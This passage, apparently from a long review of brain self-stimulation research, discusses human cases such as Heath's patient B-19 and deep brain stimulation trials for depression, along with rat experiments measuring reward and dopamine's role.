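The evidence for Redish's model therefore comes only from the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. They pressed for the second cue 74% of the time, compared with 50% for the rats that had responded least. Redish says his model predicts exactly this result, and suggests that only some animals, like some people, come to overvalue a drug. He may be right, but seven rats chosen for pressing a lot for one cue might press a lot for cues in general, and the result needs a larger experiment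 to support it.

*A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* suggests that the extra dopamine affects learning differently. Animals on cocaine or amphetamine learned less than usual from losses but no more than usual from wins. If the drugs had simply added a constant amount to every error, the animals should have learned more from wins. The result is a better fit for the floor in Redish's equation, which prevents negative errors.

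### Habit or goal?

Even if stimulation produces a teaching signal, the rat may not be learning a habit. It might learn that pressing brings the current and press to get it. Psychologists separate these possibilities with a devaluation test. They train an animal to perform an action for a reward, make the reward less valuable to it away from the place of training, and then let it perform the action again without delivering any reward. If the animal responds less than before, it was acting to get the reward; if not, the action is a habit.

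Redish describes a rat that has learned to press a lever for cheese. The experimenter gives it cheese followed by lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and then tests whether it still presses the lever. A rat that presses because it expects cheese will stop, while a rat that has merely learned that pressing is good will carry on. No cheese is given during the test, because a rat that tasted it again could learn directly that pressing now has a bad result. Rats with a little training usually stop, which shows that their behaviour is goal-directed, while rats with a lot of training usually carry on out of habit. Drugs can speed up this change. LeBlanc, Maidment and Ostlund, in *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, found that repeated cocaine exposure made rats' behaviour habitual.

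This test is difficult to run with brain stimulation because the current is hard to devalue. It has no taste or smell, which are what rats most readily associate with nausea. The experimenter can't let the rat have its fill either, since rats with hypothalamic electrodes show little sign of satiety. Panksepp tried filling rats' stomachs while they stimulated themselves. Two of them began to take breaks from pressing, but the other two carried on, including one with 59 millilitres of sugar solution in its stomach, which was dead the next morning. In people, a reward doesn't need a taste to lose its value. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a test in which 125 people, 72 of them dependent on cocaine, learned to earn points towards money before the researchers devalued some of the rewards. An experimenter can tell a person that points no longer count, but a rat has to press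 to find out that the current has become weaker, and by then it is learning something new.

One possible way around this is to use the sites where Olds found that hunger or testosterone affected self-stimulation. An experimenter could train a hungry rat to press for current at one of these sites, feed it, disconnect the current, and see whether feeding reduced its pressing. But rats soon stop pressing without current, so there would be very few presses in which to detect a difference. A free pulse to restart the pressing would deliver the reward that the test has to withhold.

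## What human patients did and said

From 1950 onwards, doctors implanted electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe mental illness, epilepsy or chronic pain, and some of these patients controlled the current themselves. Unlike rats, they could say whether it felt good, whether they just wanted more of it, or whether they stimulated themselves for some other reason. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute, but much of it is poor. The best-known experiments had serious ethical and scientific faults, and the doctors who ran them often summarized what patients said instead of quoting it.

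### Heath's patients at Tulane

Robert Heath, an American psychiatrist, founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1949 and ran it until 1980. He began implanting electrodes in 1950. Most of his patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, according to the Scientific American blog post *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. His team drilled through their skulls, guided the electrodes into place and left them there, at first for days and later for years.

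Heath's first aim was to treat schizophrenia. According to a review of Lone Frank's book *The Pleasure Shock* in The New York Review of Books, he suspected that the central problem in the illness was an inability to feel pleasure. He hoped to supply the missing pleasure by stimulating what he called the septal region, which included much more than the septal nuclei. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* (Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen, 2013) lists several other structures within it, including the diagonal band and part of the ventral striatum, the area that contains the nucleus accumbens. Heath's results therefore can't be matched to a single site on Olds's maps of the rat brain.

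In June 1952 Heath presented his results at a symposium in New Orleans. He reported "marked" or "significant" improvement in 13 of 19 patients with schizophrenia. Other psychiatrists objected that he had no adequate control group and might have put the electrodes in the wrong places. Two patients died of brain abscesses, and others had seizures and infections. The patient with the best result, by Heath's account, was a 17-year-old girl who had seizures on the operating table and spent two days in a coma.

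Heath had seen pleasurable responses before Olds and Milner did, and Baumeister argues that he missed their importance partly because he already had firm ideas about the cause of schizophrenia. Heath's theory was about pleasure, and a doctor who thinks his patients are ill because they lack pleasure will probably take a smile as a sign that the treatment is working. He has less reason to ask, as Olds did almost at once, whether the current would make anyone, ill or well, repeat an action to get more of it.

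The benefits of the treatment are doubtful. Heath later claimed that stimulating patients' "pleasure systems" stopped rage attacks in violent psychotics and relieved pain from cancer and arthritis, according to HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain*. But Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge write in Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* that the relief was short-lived and the symptoms came back when the stimulation stopped. The stimulation was sometimes unpleasant. In 1953, Heath filmed a patient who, when the current came on, shouted that he wanted to kill someone.

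### The self-stimulation studies of 1963

Heath eventually gave some patients devices for stimulating their own brains. He described two of these patients in his 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*. The fullest summary of what they did is in Delgado's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (1969). Delgado was one of the Yale researchers who had trained cats to escape brain stimulation.

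The first patient had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. He carried a small stimulator with buttons for several sites in his brain, and a counter recorded how often he used each one over 17 weeks. He most often pressed a button that stimulated the septal region. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often became impatient and anxious. The stimulation also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

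The second patient had psychomotor epilepsy, which typically begins in the temporal lobe. According to Delgado, this patient also enjoyed septal stimulation, pressed the button for it more than any other, and often had sexual thoughts while using it.

The first man had at least three possible reasons to press the same button. It felt good, it seemed to bring him close to an orgasm, and it helped him stay awake. The number of presses doesn't show which of these reasons led him to press. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". Delgado's summary, in which both patients press most for a site they enjoy, leaves out this warning. The warning is important for interpreting the rat experiments, since rats may also press quickly for reasons other than pleasure.

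The same year, Bishop, Elder and Heath (1963), in *Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man*, reported an experiment closer to Olds's work with rats. They implanted electrodes in eight structures in the brain of a 35-year-old man, including the caudate nucleus, the septal area and the amygdala, and classed the electrodes as "rewarding" or "aversive". The man had a lever and a button, each connected to one electrode at a time. The experimenters changed the connections and the settings of the current during the experiment.

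Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, use this experiment as a clear example of mind control, which they define as deliberately changing someone's behaviour by stimulating their brain without their consent. Bishop and his colleagues called the man "clearly nonnormal" but never stated that he had agreed to the experiment or understood its purpose. Switching the connections is a good way to find out which electrodes a person will work to activate, but it doesn't show how the current feels.

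### Patient B-19

Heath's most notorious patient was a 24-year-old man known as B-19. He had temporal lobe epilepsy and chronic suidical depression, and had used drugs including amphetamines, barbiturates, marijuana, tranquilizers and paint thinner. The military had discharged him after a month for "homosexual tendencies". He was in custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part.

Heath implanted electrodes at several sites in B-19's brain and let him stimulate himself for limited periods. B-19 pressed the button for the septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. If the session with 1,500 presses also lasted three hours, as later accounts report, he pressed about 500 times an hour. Olds often recorded ten times that rate at the rear of the rat hypothalamus, but he found a similar rate in the diagonal band, which lies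 within the area Heath called the septal region.

Heath wrote that the stimulation gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. B-19 protested whenever the staff took the device away and pleaded for a few more presses. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence that B-19 reported and the researchers observed. These are the researchers' summaries, so it is hard to know how strongly B-19 would have described these feelings himself.

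Heath ran the experiment to make B-19 attracted to women. Before the stimulation, Heath showed him a pornographic film of a man and a woman, which repelled him. After B-19 had been stimulating himself, the film aroused him. With the Louisiana attorney general's permission, Heath then hired a 21-year-old prostitute to spend two hours with B-19 in the laboratory. They had sex while Heath recorded B-19's brain activity through the electrodes. Heath said afterward that B-19 had remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but a later review of Heath's work casts doubt on this.

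Even Heath's account doesn't show a change in orientation. The psychiatrist Gregory Berns argued that if Heath stimulated the septal region during the encounter, B-19 "could probably have sex with anything placed in front of him". Heath told two journalists that his team had stimulated B-19 "a few times" for it. The result therefore suggests that the current increased sexual arousal, which Heath already knew.

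The experiment rested on the view, then standard in American psychiatry, that homosexuality was a disorder. B-19's consent also means little by modern standards, because he was in custody, suicidal and dependent on the man who wanted to experiment on him. Heath's team had already mistreated other patients by giving LSD and mescaline to people with schizophrenia who had electrodes in their brains, to study the psychotic symptoms the drugs provoked.

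The scientific faults are just as serious. B-19 and everyone who observed him knew what Heath hoped to find, so B-19 might have reported pleasure or interest in women to please his doctor. Heath could have checked for this by switching the current on and off without telling B-19 or the observers when it was on. Elliot Valenstein, who had studied hypothalamic stimulation in rats, accused Heath of working without controls and "reading what he wanted into the data". Surbeck and colleagues note that temporal lobe epilepsy often changes sexual behaviour, most commonly by reducing it, so B-19's illness may have made his reaction to the current atypical.

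*The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) found that press and professional accounts of the Tulane work were nearly all admiring for almost twenty years. That changed in the early 1970s. Protesters with signs reading "Stop the Mind Control" gathered outside a conference Heath attended in May 1972, and a Senate subcommittee summoned him the next year. Some neurosurgeons still think well of him. AANS Neurosurgeon's *In Review*, another review of Frank's book, calls him "an incredible pioneer".

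### A woman who neglected her family

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a later case, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus to treat chronic pain. The thalamus lies deep in the brain and relays sensory signals to the cortex. According to io9's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*, she had been in pain for more than a decade after an injury and had tried several drugs for it.

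One woman could stimulate her brain at home, and at the worst times she did so all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She adjusted the device so often that she developed an open sore on her finger. In the clinic, the current gave her erotic feelings, often with "an undercurrent of anxiety", and she became sexually aroused but did not have an orgasm. It also made her extremely thirsty, and she drank a great deal and felt alternately hot and cold.

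Brain scans showed that the stimulation increased the use of glucose, the brain's main fuel, in both halves of her brain, so the current was affecting much more than the tissue around the electrode. Portenoy and his colleagues concluded that deep brain stimulation can be addictive. The case supports that, since the woman kept pressing even though it seriously harmed the rest of her life. But it is less useful for explaining the behavior of Olds's rats, because her electrode was in a different part of the brain. She may also have begun pressing to relieve her pain, although that wouldn't explain the thirst or the sexual arousal.

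### Pleasure or craving?

Berridge and Kringelbach reinterpreted both cases in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008). They argue that textbooks have too readily accepted B-19's electrode as a source of intense pleasure. Heath never quoted him as saying anything like "that feels nice". The current aroused him but did not bring him to orgasm or replace sex. It made him want to have sex and to press the button again. In the woman's case, they point out that her descriptions are mostly of thirst and anxiety and give no clear evidence of pleasure.

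They suggest instead that the current produced "wanting", which would attach to whatever the patient noticed at the time, especially the button. Patients might then want to press again without enjoying the result or even expecting to enjoy it. They might also say that life suddenly seemed more attractive, which a doctor could easily record as pleasure.

This explanation accounts for the woman's thirst, which resembles the drinking that hypothalamic stimulation can cause in rats. It also explains why Heath's patient with narcolepsy kept pressing when he was impatient and anxious. And it fits B-19's pleading better than habit does, because a habit might make someone press a button in front of him but gives him no reason to beg for it once it has gone.

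But the lack of an exclamation from B-19 is weak evidence that he felt no pleasure. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, and we don't have a full transcript to check this against. Even readers who distrust Heath's summary can't safely conclude the opposite from what he chose to leave out. The lack of an orgasm doesn't show much either, since people usually enjoy sexual arousal before they reach one.

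Kringelbach and Berridge went further in Scientific American, writing that they had never found evidence that such an electrode was "expressly pleasurable" to a patient. This is too strong, because the man with narcolepsy said that his septal button made him feel "good", and he pressed it more than any other. His pleasure was mixed with frustration, though, and may have been much weaker than his urge to continue.

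Heath also reported more intense pleasure from a chemical than from electrical stimulation. In the early 1960s, his team put small amounts of acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, into the septal region of a woman with epilepsy. She became mildly euphoric after about 15 minutes and then had repeated orgasms. The team repeated the procedure at least 14 times. Surbeck and colleagues note that electrical stimulation of the region aroused 54 of Heath's patients to varying degrees but never produced an orgasm. If Heath's reports are accurate, the region can contribute to intense pleasure, but an electric current is a poor way to produce it.

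### Reports from other brain sites

Delgado describes a much larger study of 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. The researchers implanted 643 electrode contacts, mainly in the front part of the brain, and grouped them by the patients' reactions:

| Reaction to stimulation | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Relaxed and at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 |
| In a definitely good mood, often smiling | 31 |
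| Strongly euphoric, laughing and wanting more | 8 |
| Sometimes pleasant, sometimes unpleasant | 38 |
| Enjoyment, then complete satisfaction ("orgasm") | 3 |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or other unpleasant reactions | About 200 |

Patients showed clear enjoyment at 42 of the contacts, or about one in fifteen. This suggests that stimulation can be pleasant, though it rarely produced anything like bliss. At the eight most euphoric contacts, patients enjoyed the stimulation and wanted more. At the three contacts classed as "orgasm", they enjoyed it and then wanted no more for a while. These reactions would be unexpected if stimulation produced only wanting. The mild relaxation at the 360 contacts is weaker evidence of pleasure, because a patient might relax during a quiet session for many reasons.

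One of Delgado's patients, a 36-year-old woman with epilepsy, felt a pleasant tingling down the left side of her body when he stimulated her right temporal lobe. She said she enjoyed it "very much". Stimulating other points did not affect her mood.

Delgado tested an 11-year-old boy with severe epilepsy more carefully. During a recorded interview, his team stimulated various points for five seconds at a time, about four minutes apart, in an order fixed in advance. After they first stimulated one point on the left temporal lobe, the boy, who had been silent for five minutes, exclaimed that he liked it and that they could keep him there longer. He made similar remarks after eight of the 16 stimulations of that point, and none during the 22 minutes when they stimulated other points. General cheerfulness or a wish to please the interviewer can't easily explain this difference.

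However, Delgado's team controlled the current in these tests, so they don't show whether the patients would have pressed a button thousands of times. The patients' electrodes were also in the temporal lobe, not the septal region. The dispute has lasted in large part because the clearest reports of pleasure come from people who weren't stimulating themselves, while the reports from people who pressed compulsively are brief and ambiguous.

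More recent cases have the same limitation. Surbeck and colleagues describe a 49-year-old woman with epilepsy who felt what they call orgasmic ecstasy when they stimulated her hippocampus, first on the left side and later on the right. After both left-side stimulations, abnormal electrical activity continued for 17 or 18 seconds and spread to other regions, including the insula. Stimulating the right side set off a 45-second seizure discharge. She had already had orgasmic feelings before some of her ordinary seizures, so the pleasure probably came from seizure activity across several regions.

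Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes can cause pleasure. Brainstem stimulation gave one of Kringelbach's patients, an amputee with pain in his missing limb, deep feelings of pleasure as well as pain relief. They dispute only whether the classic self-stimulation electrodes caused pleasure.

### Deep brain stimulation and mood

In modern deep brain stimulation, a battery-powered device under the skin sends regular pulses to electrodes in the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and have tested it for severe psychiatric illness. Doctors normally choose the settings, so patients rarely have a chance to stimulate themselves as B-19 did. But doctors often ask patients how different settings feel.

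In a German case published in 2012 and described in The New York Review of Books, a young man with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a classic self-stimulation site. At one volt he was still sad and anxious. At four volts he rated his happiness ten out of ten and his anxiety zero. At five he was so euphoric that he felt he was losing control. He asked for four volts, but his doctors chose three, which left him "relatively happy".

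This is much better evidence of pleasure than B-19's presses, because the man rated his happiness directly and his ratings changed with the voltage. He also turned down the strongest current, somewhat like the rats that limited their own stimulation when they could adjust it. But he was only one patient, and his expectations may have influenced his ratings.

Mr B, a 59-year-old Dutch patient with similar electrodes, had never had much interest in music, but about six months after his stimulation started he began listening only to Johnny Cash. He lost interest when the batteries ran down and regained it when the doctors restored the power. He didn't feel compelled to listen. The stimulation seems to have made the songs more appealing to him, which fits Berridge's account of wanting, but he also plainly enjoyed them. Wanting and enjoyment usually go together in ordinary life, and a case like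 this can't separate them.

### The medial forebrain bundle and depression

Surgeons have also stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, the tract where stimulation makes rats press a lever most vigorously, in people whose depression had not improved with other treatments. The idea, as *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation* explains, is that patients lose pleasure and motivation because the brain's reward circuits work poorly. In the first trial, six of seven patients improved by more than half on depression scales within a week, according to the review *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression*. That trial had no sham group, in which patients have the operation but receive no current.

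Coenen, Bewernick and colleagues (2019), in *Superolateral medial forebrain bundle deep brain stimulation in major depression*, added a comparison with sham stimulation. Their 16 patients had each tried about 19 antidepressant treatments, and their current episodes of depression had lasted about ten years on average. The researchers randomly assigned them after surgery to eight weeks of real or sham stimulation. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew who was in which group. Everyone then received real stimulation.

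Over the year of treatment, the patients' average depression score fell from 29.6 to 12.9, and by the end half no longer met the study's threshold for depression. But during the first eight weeks, the groups with and without current both improved, and the researchers found no clear difference between them. Coenen and colleagues suggest that inserting the electrode may have had an effect, perhaps by slightly damaging nearby tissue, and that the attention patients received may also have helped. With only 16 patients, the trial could also have missed a real difference. The later improvement is encouraging, but every patient was then receiving current, so it doesn't show how much the current helped.

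During the sham phase, patients who were asked which group they were in guessed no better than chance. One patient who improved on sham stimulation was convinced the current was on, and one who didn't improve on real stimulation was convinced it was off. They seem to have judged by their mood rather than by any sensation from the current. If the stimulation had felt as good as rats' behaviour is often taken to suggest, the patients receiving it should have noticed.

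Coenen and colleagues saw no euphoria or laughter either, during surgical testing of the electrodes or later adjustments. One patient had three days of hypomania, an abnormally elevated and energetic state, which ended when they changed the settings. During surgery, they looked for an "appetitive motivation response" as a sign that the electrode was in the right place. That fits the wanting theory better than the pleasure theory.

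The comparison with rats is limited, though, because Olds's rats triggered short bursts of stimulation, whereas these patients received it continuously and might have stopped noticing its effects. The doctors also kept the current low enough to avoid double vision. A brief, strong burst might feel quite different, and severely depressed people might not respond to it as others would.

Other trials have had mixed results. Two company-sponsored trials of stimulation at other sites ended early without showing a benefit over sham, while one that adapted the treatment more closely to each patient did find a difference. Research on the medial forebrain bundle continues, and Soares's *Deep brain stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle* (2023) reported preliminary signs of benefit from a trial in Houston. Pallikaras and Shizgal note that longer controlled trials at this site have not yet clearly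 distinguished the effects of real stimulation from those of sham, but they also cite patients who relapsed quickly when the current stopped and recovered when it resumed.

Pallikaras and Shizgal suspect that brain stimulation for depression, if it works, restores motivation more than enjoyment. Depressed people tend to rate sugar solutions as highly as anyone else, but they are less willing to work for rewards and expect less from them. Stimulation might correct these problems without making anything more pleasant. To test this, Pallikaras and Shizgal suggest measuring patients' motivation, decisions and enjoyment before treatment and again once the current is on, or when patients choose to pause it.

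## Which nerve fibres carry the effect, and how its strength is measured

An electrode in the medial forebrain bundle excites every kind of fibre that passes close enough to its tip, and in the rat the bundle has at least 50 components. Recording from a fibre doesn't show whether it matters for reward, because a fibre unrelated to reward could also fire with every pulse. From the 1960s onwards, researchers instead changed the timing or strength of the pulses, measured how much stimulation a rat then needed to keep pressing a lever, and worked out what sort of fibre would give that result. This approach also produced better measures of reward than the rate of pressing.

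### Pairs of pulses

After a nerve fibre fires, it cannot fire again for a short time, called its refractory period. Thick fibres coated in myelin, a fatty layer that speeds up impulses, recover faster than thin, uncoated ones. Deutsch, who proposed the fading-drive theory, realized that an experimenter could estimate the refractory period from a rat's behaviour.

The experimenter first finds how many single pulses a burst must contain for the rat to press at a chosen rate, such as half its maximum, then replaces each pulse with a pair and finds how many pairs the rat needs. If the rat needed 40 single pulses, it also needs 40 pairs when the second pulse of each pair comes too soon, because the fibres are still refractory and the second pulse has no effect. Once all the fibres have recovered, each pair counts as two pulses and the rat needs only 20. At a gap where it needs 30 pairs, the second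 pulse is about a third as effective as the first, since 40/30 − 1 = 0.33. Lengthening the gap in small fractions of a millisecond shows when the fibres recover. Fibres that fire without contributing to reward don't affect the result, because they don't change how many pulses the rat needs.

Shizgal and his colleagues extended the method to two electrodes spaced along the bundle. An impulse that starts partway along a fibre travels in both directions. If the same fibre passes both electrodes and the second pulse follows soon after the first, the impulses meet between the electrodes and cancel out, so one of the pulses adds nothing to the effect. The second pulse adds to the effect only when the gap between pulses is longer than the time an impulse takes to travel between the electrodes plus the refractory period. For example, if the electrodes are 3 millimetres apart, the second pulse starts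 to have an effect at 1.5 milliseconds, and the refractory period is 0.5 milliseconds, the impulse takes 1 millisecond to travel between the electrodes, a speed of 3 metres a second.

In 1986 Catherine Bielajew and Shizgal found which way the impulses that matter for reward travel by blocking impulses at one site while stimulating another. In at least some of the fibres, these impulses run from the front of the brain towards the back.

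As Pallikaras and Shizgal explain, these findings suggest that the fibres are mostly myelinated and descend through the bundle. Dopamine axons in the rat, by contrast, are thin and unmyelinated, conduct impulses slowly, take a long time to recover, and run up from the midbrain to the forebrain. They also need a much stronger current to fire. Rats press vigorously for pulses too weak to excite many of these axons directly, according to Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*.

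This evidence contradicts a simpler idea, still in some textbooks, that the electrodes were rewarding because they excited dopamine axons directly. In the 1960s anatomists learned to make dopamine fibres glow under a microscope, and other researchers noticed that rewarding sites clustered along their paths. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *Dopamine and Beyond*, describe how this led many people to the dopamine explanation. Specialists knew that the clustering was only a correlation and that some sites did not fit, but those qualifications tended to disappear as the idea spread.

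The behavioural evidence is also indirect. Researchers have used it to describe the fibres in detail, but nobody has yet identified them. Recordings have shown roughly where some of their cell bodies might lie, but tracing individual fibres through such a crowded tract was very difficult until recently.

### Counting impulses

An experimenter can make a burst of stimulation more rewarding by raising the current, which excites fibres farther from the electrode, or by raising the pulse frequency, which makes the same fibres fire more often. Charles Gallistel and his colleagues proposed the counter model, in which the reward from a burst of fixed length depends only on the number of fibres multiplied by their firing rate. A hundred fibres firing 50 times a second should therefore be as rewarding as 200 fibres firing 25 times a second, because both produce 5,000 impulses a second.

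Experimenters can test this by raising the pulse frequency, and they find that a lower current then keeps the rat working at the same rate. This works only while the fibres keep up with the pulses. Breton and colleagues assume in their equations that each pulse triggers one impulse up to about 340 pulses a second, after which firing levels off abruptly. Rodent dopamine neurons can't sustain even 130 impulses a second.

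The rewarding effect builds up during a burst of current, so a shorter burst has to be stronger to reach the same level. But beyond a certain length, extending the burst doesn't make the rat work any harder for it. Hernandez, Breton and colleagues (2010), in *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit*, explain this by assuming that the rat remembers only the peak of the effect.

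### How reward grows with firing

The counter model predicts which bursts are equally rewarding, but not how much more rewarding one burst is than another. To measure this, Gallistel's group gave rats two levers that delivered different bursts at unpredictable intervals. Animals in this situation tend to divide their time in proportion to the value of each lever, a regularity psychologists call the matching law. If both levers deliver bursts equally often and a rat spends three quarters of its time at one, that lever's burst is about three times as rewarding as the other's.

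The experiments showed that reward rises steeply with pulse frequency and then levels off. It does so at frequencies the fibres can easily follow, so the limit must lie farther along in the brain. Shizgal's group describes the relationship with this equation:

R = K·f^g / (f^g + F^g)

R is the strength of the reward and f is the pulse frequency. K is the greatest reward that stimulation at the site can produce, F is the frequency that gives half of that maximum, and g controls how steeply the reward rises. In an invented example, F is 50 pulses a second and g is 5. At 50 pulses a second, the two terms in the denominator are equal, so the reward is half the maximum. At 100 pulses a second, f is twice F, and since 2^5 = 32, the reward is 32/33 of the maximum, or about 97%.

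Now suppose the experimenter raises the current until it excites twice as many reward fibres. According to the counter model, half the pulse frequency now produces the same number of impulses, so F falls to 25:

| Pulses a second | Reward with F = 50 | Reward with twice the fibres (F = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3% of maximum | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% |
| 75 | 88% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 97% | Over 99% |

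Doubling the number of fibres makes a large difference to the reward at 25 pulses a second and almost none at 100, and it never raises K, the maximum reward. Changing F alters sensitivity, which is how much stimulation it takes to reach a given share of that maximum, while changing K alters gain by multiplying the reward at every frequency by the same factor.

The distinction suggests another explanation for the plateau Olds found in the diagonal band, where stronger currents stopped making rats press faster. He thought the stronger currents weren't exciting any more reward cells, but the reward itself may have levelled off at a low maximum at that site. Pressing rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

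### The curve-shift method

Most experimenters now test a drug at a range of pulse frequencies rather than at a single strength of stimulation. They first measure how fast a rat presses at each frequency, from those too low to be worth pressing for to the highest it can tolerate, and draw a curve through the results. They then repeat the test with the drug to see whether the curve moves. If the rat reaches half its top rate at a lower frequency than before, the curve has shifted to the left, and experimenters have usually concluded that the stimulation has become more rewarding.

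Drugs that affect dopamine shift the curve consistently. In one experiment that Pallikaras and Shizgal describe, amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, moved the curve left, and the dopamine blocker pimozide moved it right. When rats received both drugs, the effects cancelled out. Results like these were among the main reasons for believing that dopamine carries the reward signal. They also fit Wise's comparison of a rat on pimozide to one whose current the experimenter has turned down.

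A sideways shift in the curve does not always mean that the reward has changed. When experimenters added weight to the lever, the curve moved sideways even though the stimulation was the same. Each burst now took more effort to earn, so the rat would work only for stronger ones. Supporters of the method had argued that it separates reward from the ability to move, because a change in reward should shift the curve sideways, while a drug that made the rat clumsy should only lower its top.

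Hernandez and colleagues showed the same thing by varying how long a rat had to hold down the lever. Cocaine shifted one rat's curve to the left when a burst required a total of 4 seconds of holding. When they raised the requirement to 10 seconds, the curve moved back to almost exactly where it had been without the drug. A sideways shift can therefore mean that the reward is stronger, that it seems less demanding to earn, or both.

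Another common test has the same weakness in reverse. Experimenters keep raising the number of presses needed for each burst until the rat gives up. A rat that holds out longer may mind the work less, but it may also be getting a stronger reward.

### The reward mountain

Andreas Arvanitogiannis and Shizgal dealt with the problem by varying both the strength of the stimulation and what the rat had to do to earn it in the same experiment. In later versions of their method, the rat earns a burst by holding down a lever for a set total number of seconds, called the price. It can let go and come back without losing the time already counted. The experimenters measure the share of the available time that the rat spends working rather than grooming, resting or exploring.

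Plotted against pulse frequency and price, this share forms a surface like the corner of a plateau, which the researchers call the reward mountain. When the stimulation is strong and cheap, the rat works nearly all the time. The surface falls away as the stimulation gets weaker or the price goes up. The equation that Breton and colleagues start from, leaving out the small amounts of working and resting that remain at the extremes, is:

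T = (R/K)^a / [(R/K)^a + (P/Pe)^a]

T is the share of time spent working, P is the price, and a sets how sharply the rat responds to changes in payoff. Pe is the price at which the rat spends half its time working for the strongest possible reward. *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking* describes it as the price at which such a reward is as attractive as everything else the rat could be doing. In earlier experiments with electrical stimulation, the median Pe was a little under 12 seconds.

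To see how this helps, take the invented case again, with F at 50 and g at 5, and let Pe be 10 seconds and a be 2. Imagine one drug that halves F and another that doubles Pe:

| | 50 pulses a second, price 10 seconds | 200 pulses a second, price 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% of time working | 20% |
| Drug that halves F | 48% | 20% |
| Drug that doubles Pe | 50% | 50% |

An experimenter who tested only the weaker stimulation could hardly tell the drugs apart. At 200 pulses a second the reward is already close to its maximum, so making the brain more sensitive to the pulses doesn't make the rat work more, but doubling Pe does. By measuring across the whole surface, the experimenter can tell whether the mountain has moved along the frequency axis, meaning F has changed, or along the price axis, meaning Pe has changed.

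The method is slow, and in one study it took about three months to test each rat. A test of its assumptions also gave mixed results. Breton and colleagues compared quarter-second bursts with one-second bursts. The longer bursts should have reduced the frequency the rats needed without changing how much work they would do for the strongest reward. The frequency fell in all six rats, but the amount of work stayed the same in only three. They suspect that at some sites the electrode excites two reward circuits that add up impulses separately. If so, the single curve in the equation is too simple for those sites.

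### What dopamine drugs change

If dopamine neurons simply passed on the impulses from the electrode, a drug that strengthened their signal should act like extra current. The rat would need fewer pulses for the same reward, and the mountain would move along the frequency axis.

Shizgal's group tested GBR12909, which blocks the protein that clears dopamine after its release, so more dopamine stays active for longer. The drug reliably increased the amount of work rats would do for the stimulation in 7 of 10 cases, but didn't reliably change the stimulation frequency they needed in any. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and Shizgal tested pimozide in *A new view of the effect of dopamine receptor antagonism*. It reduced the amount of work rats would do in five of six rats, by about 20% on average, and again had no reliable effect on frequency.

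The dose of pimozide was so low that curve-shift studies using similar amounts had mostly found no effect. The reward curve is so steep that a small increase in pulse frequency makes up for a large increase in the work required for each reward. Those studies could therefore have missed a real change in how much the rats would work, because the sideways shift it produced was too small to detect. At higher doses the rats stopped working or worked too little to measure.

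Cocaine, which acts on several chemical systems as well as dopamine, had a larger effect. Hernandez and colleagues found that all seven of their rats would work two to four times as much for stimulation while receiving cocaine. Some also needed a lower stimulation frequency, although this change was smaller. Across four studies of drugs that affect dopamine signalling, including one of a cannabinoid blocker, Pallikaras and Shizgal count 27 of 32 rats with no shift along the frequency axis. The pattern is strong but has exceptions, and most of the evidence comes from one research group.

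A shift in price has several possible causes. The drug might change K, so that every burst is worth more or less than before. It might change how tiring or tedious holding down the lever seems, as some researchers expect because they think dopamine mainly affects an animal's willingness to make an effort. Or it might change how much the rat values grooming and exploring. Hernandez and his colleagues doubt that this last change can explain cocaine's effect, because the price rose tenfold or more in pilot tests with higher doses, and other activities can't become worth less than nothing. The mountain method can't be used to distinguish between the first two causes, because doubling the value of each burst and halving the perceived effort have the same effect on the rat's behaviour.

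The pimozide results weaken the old objection that these drugs just impair movement. A rat that struggled to reach the lever or hold it down should have worked less even when the reward was strong and took little work to earn, but only one of the six rats did. The results also suggest that Wise's comparison is wrong in one respect, because turning down the current moves the mountain along the frequency axis and pimozide does not. The drug may still have made each burst less rewarding, but if so, it acted after the brain had turned the impulses into a reward signal.

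### The series-circuit hypothesis

By the 1980s, researchers had good evidence that the electrode mainly excited fibres that did not release dopamine, and equally good evidence that dopamine drugs changed how hard rats worked. The series-circuit hypothesis reconciled these findings by proposing that the myelinated fibres run down to the midbrain and excite dopamine neurons there, directly or through other cells, and that the firing of the dopamine neurons produces the reward. Dopamine would then be essential even though the current directly excited few dopamine axons.

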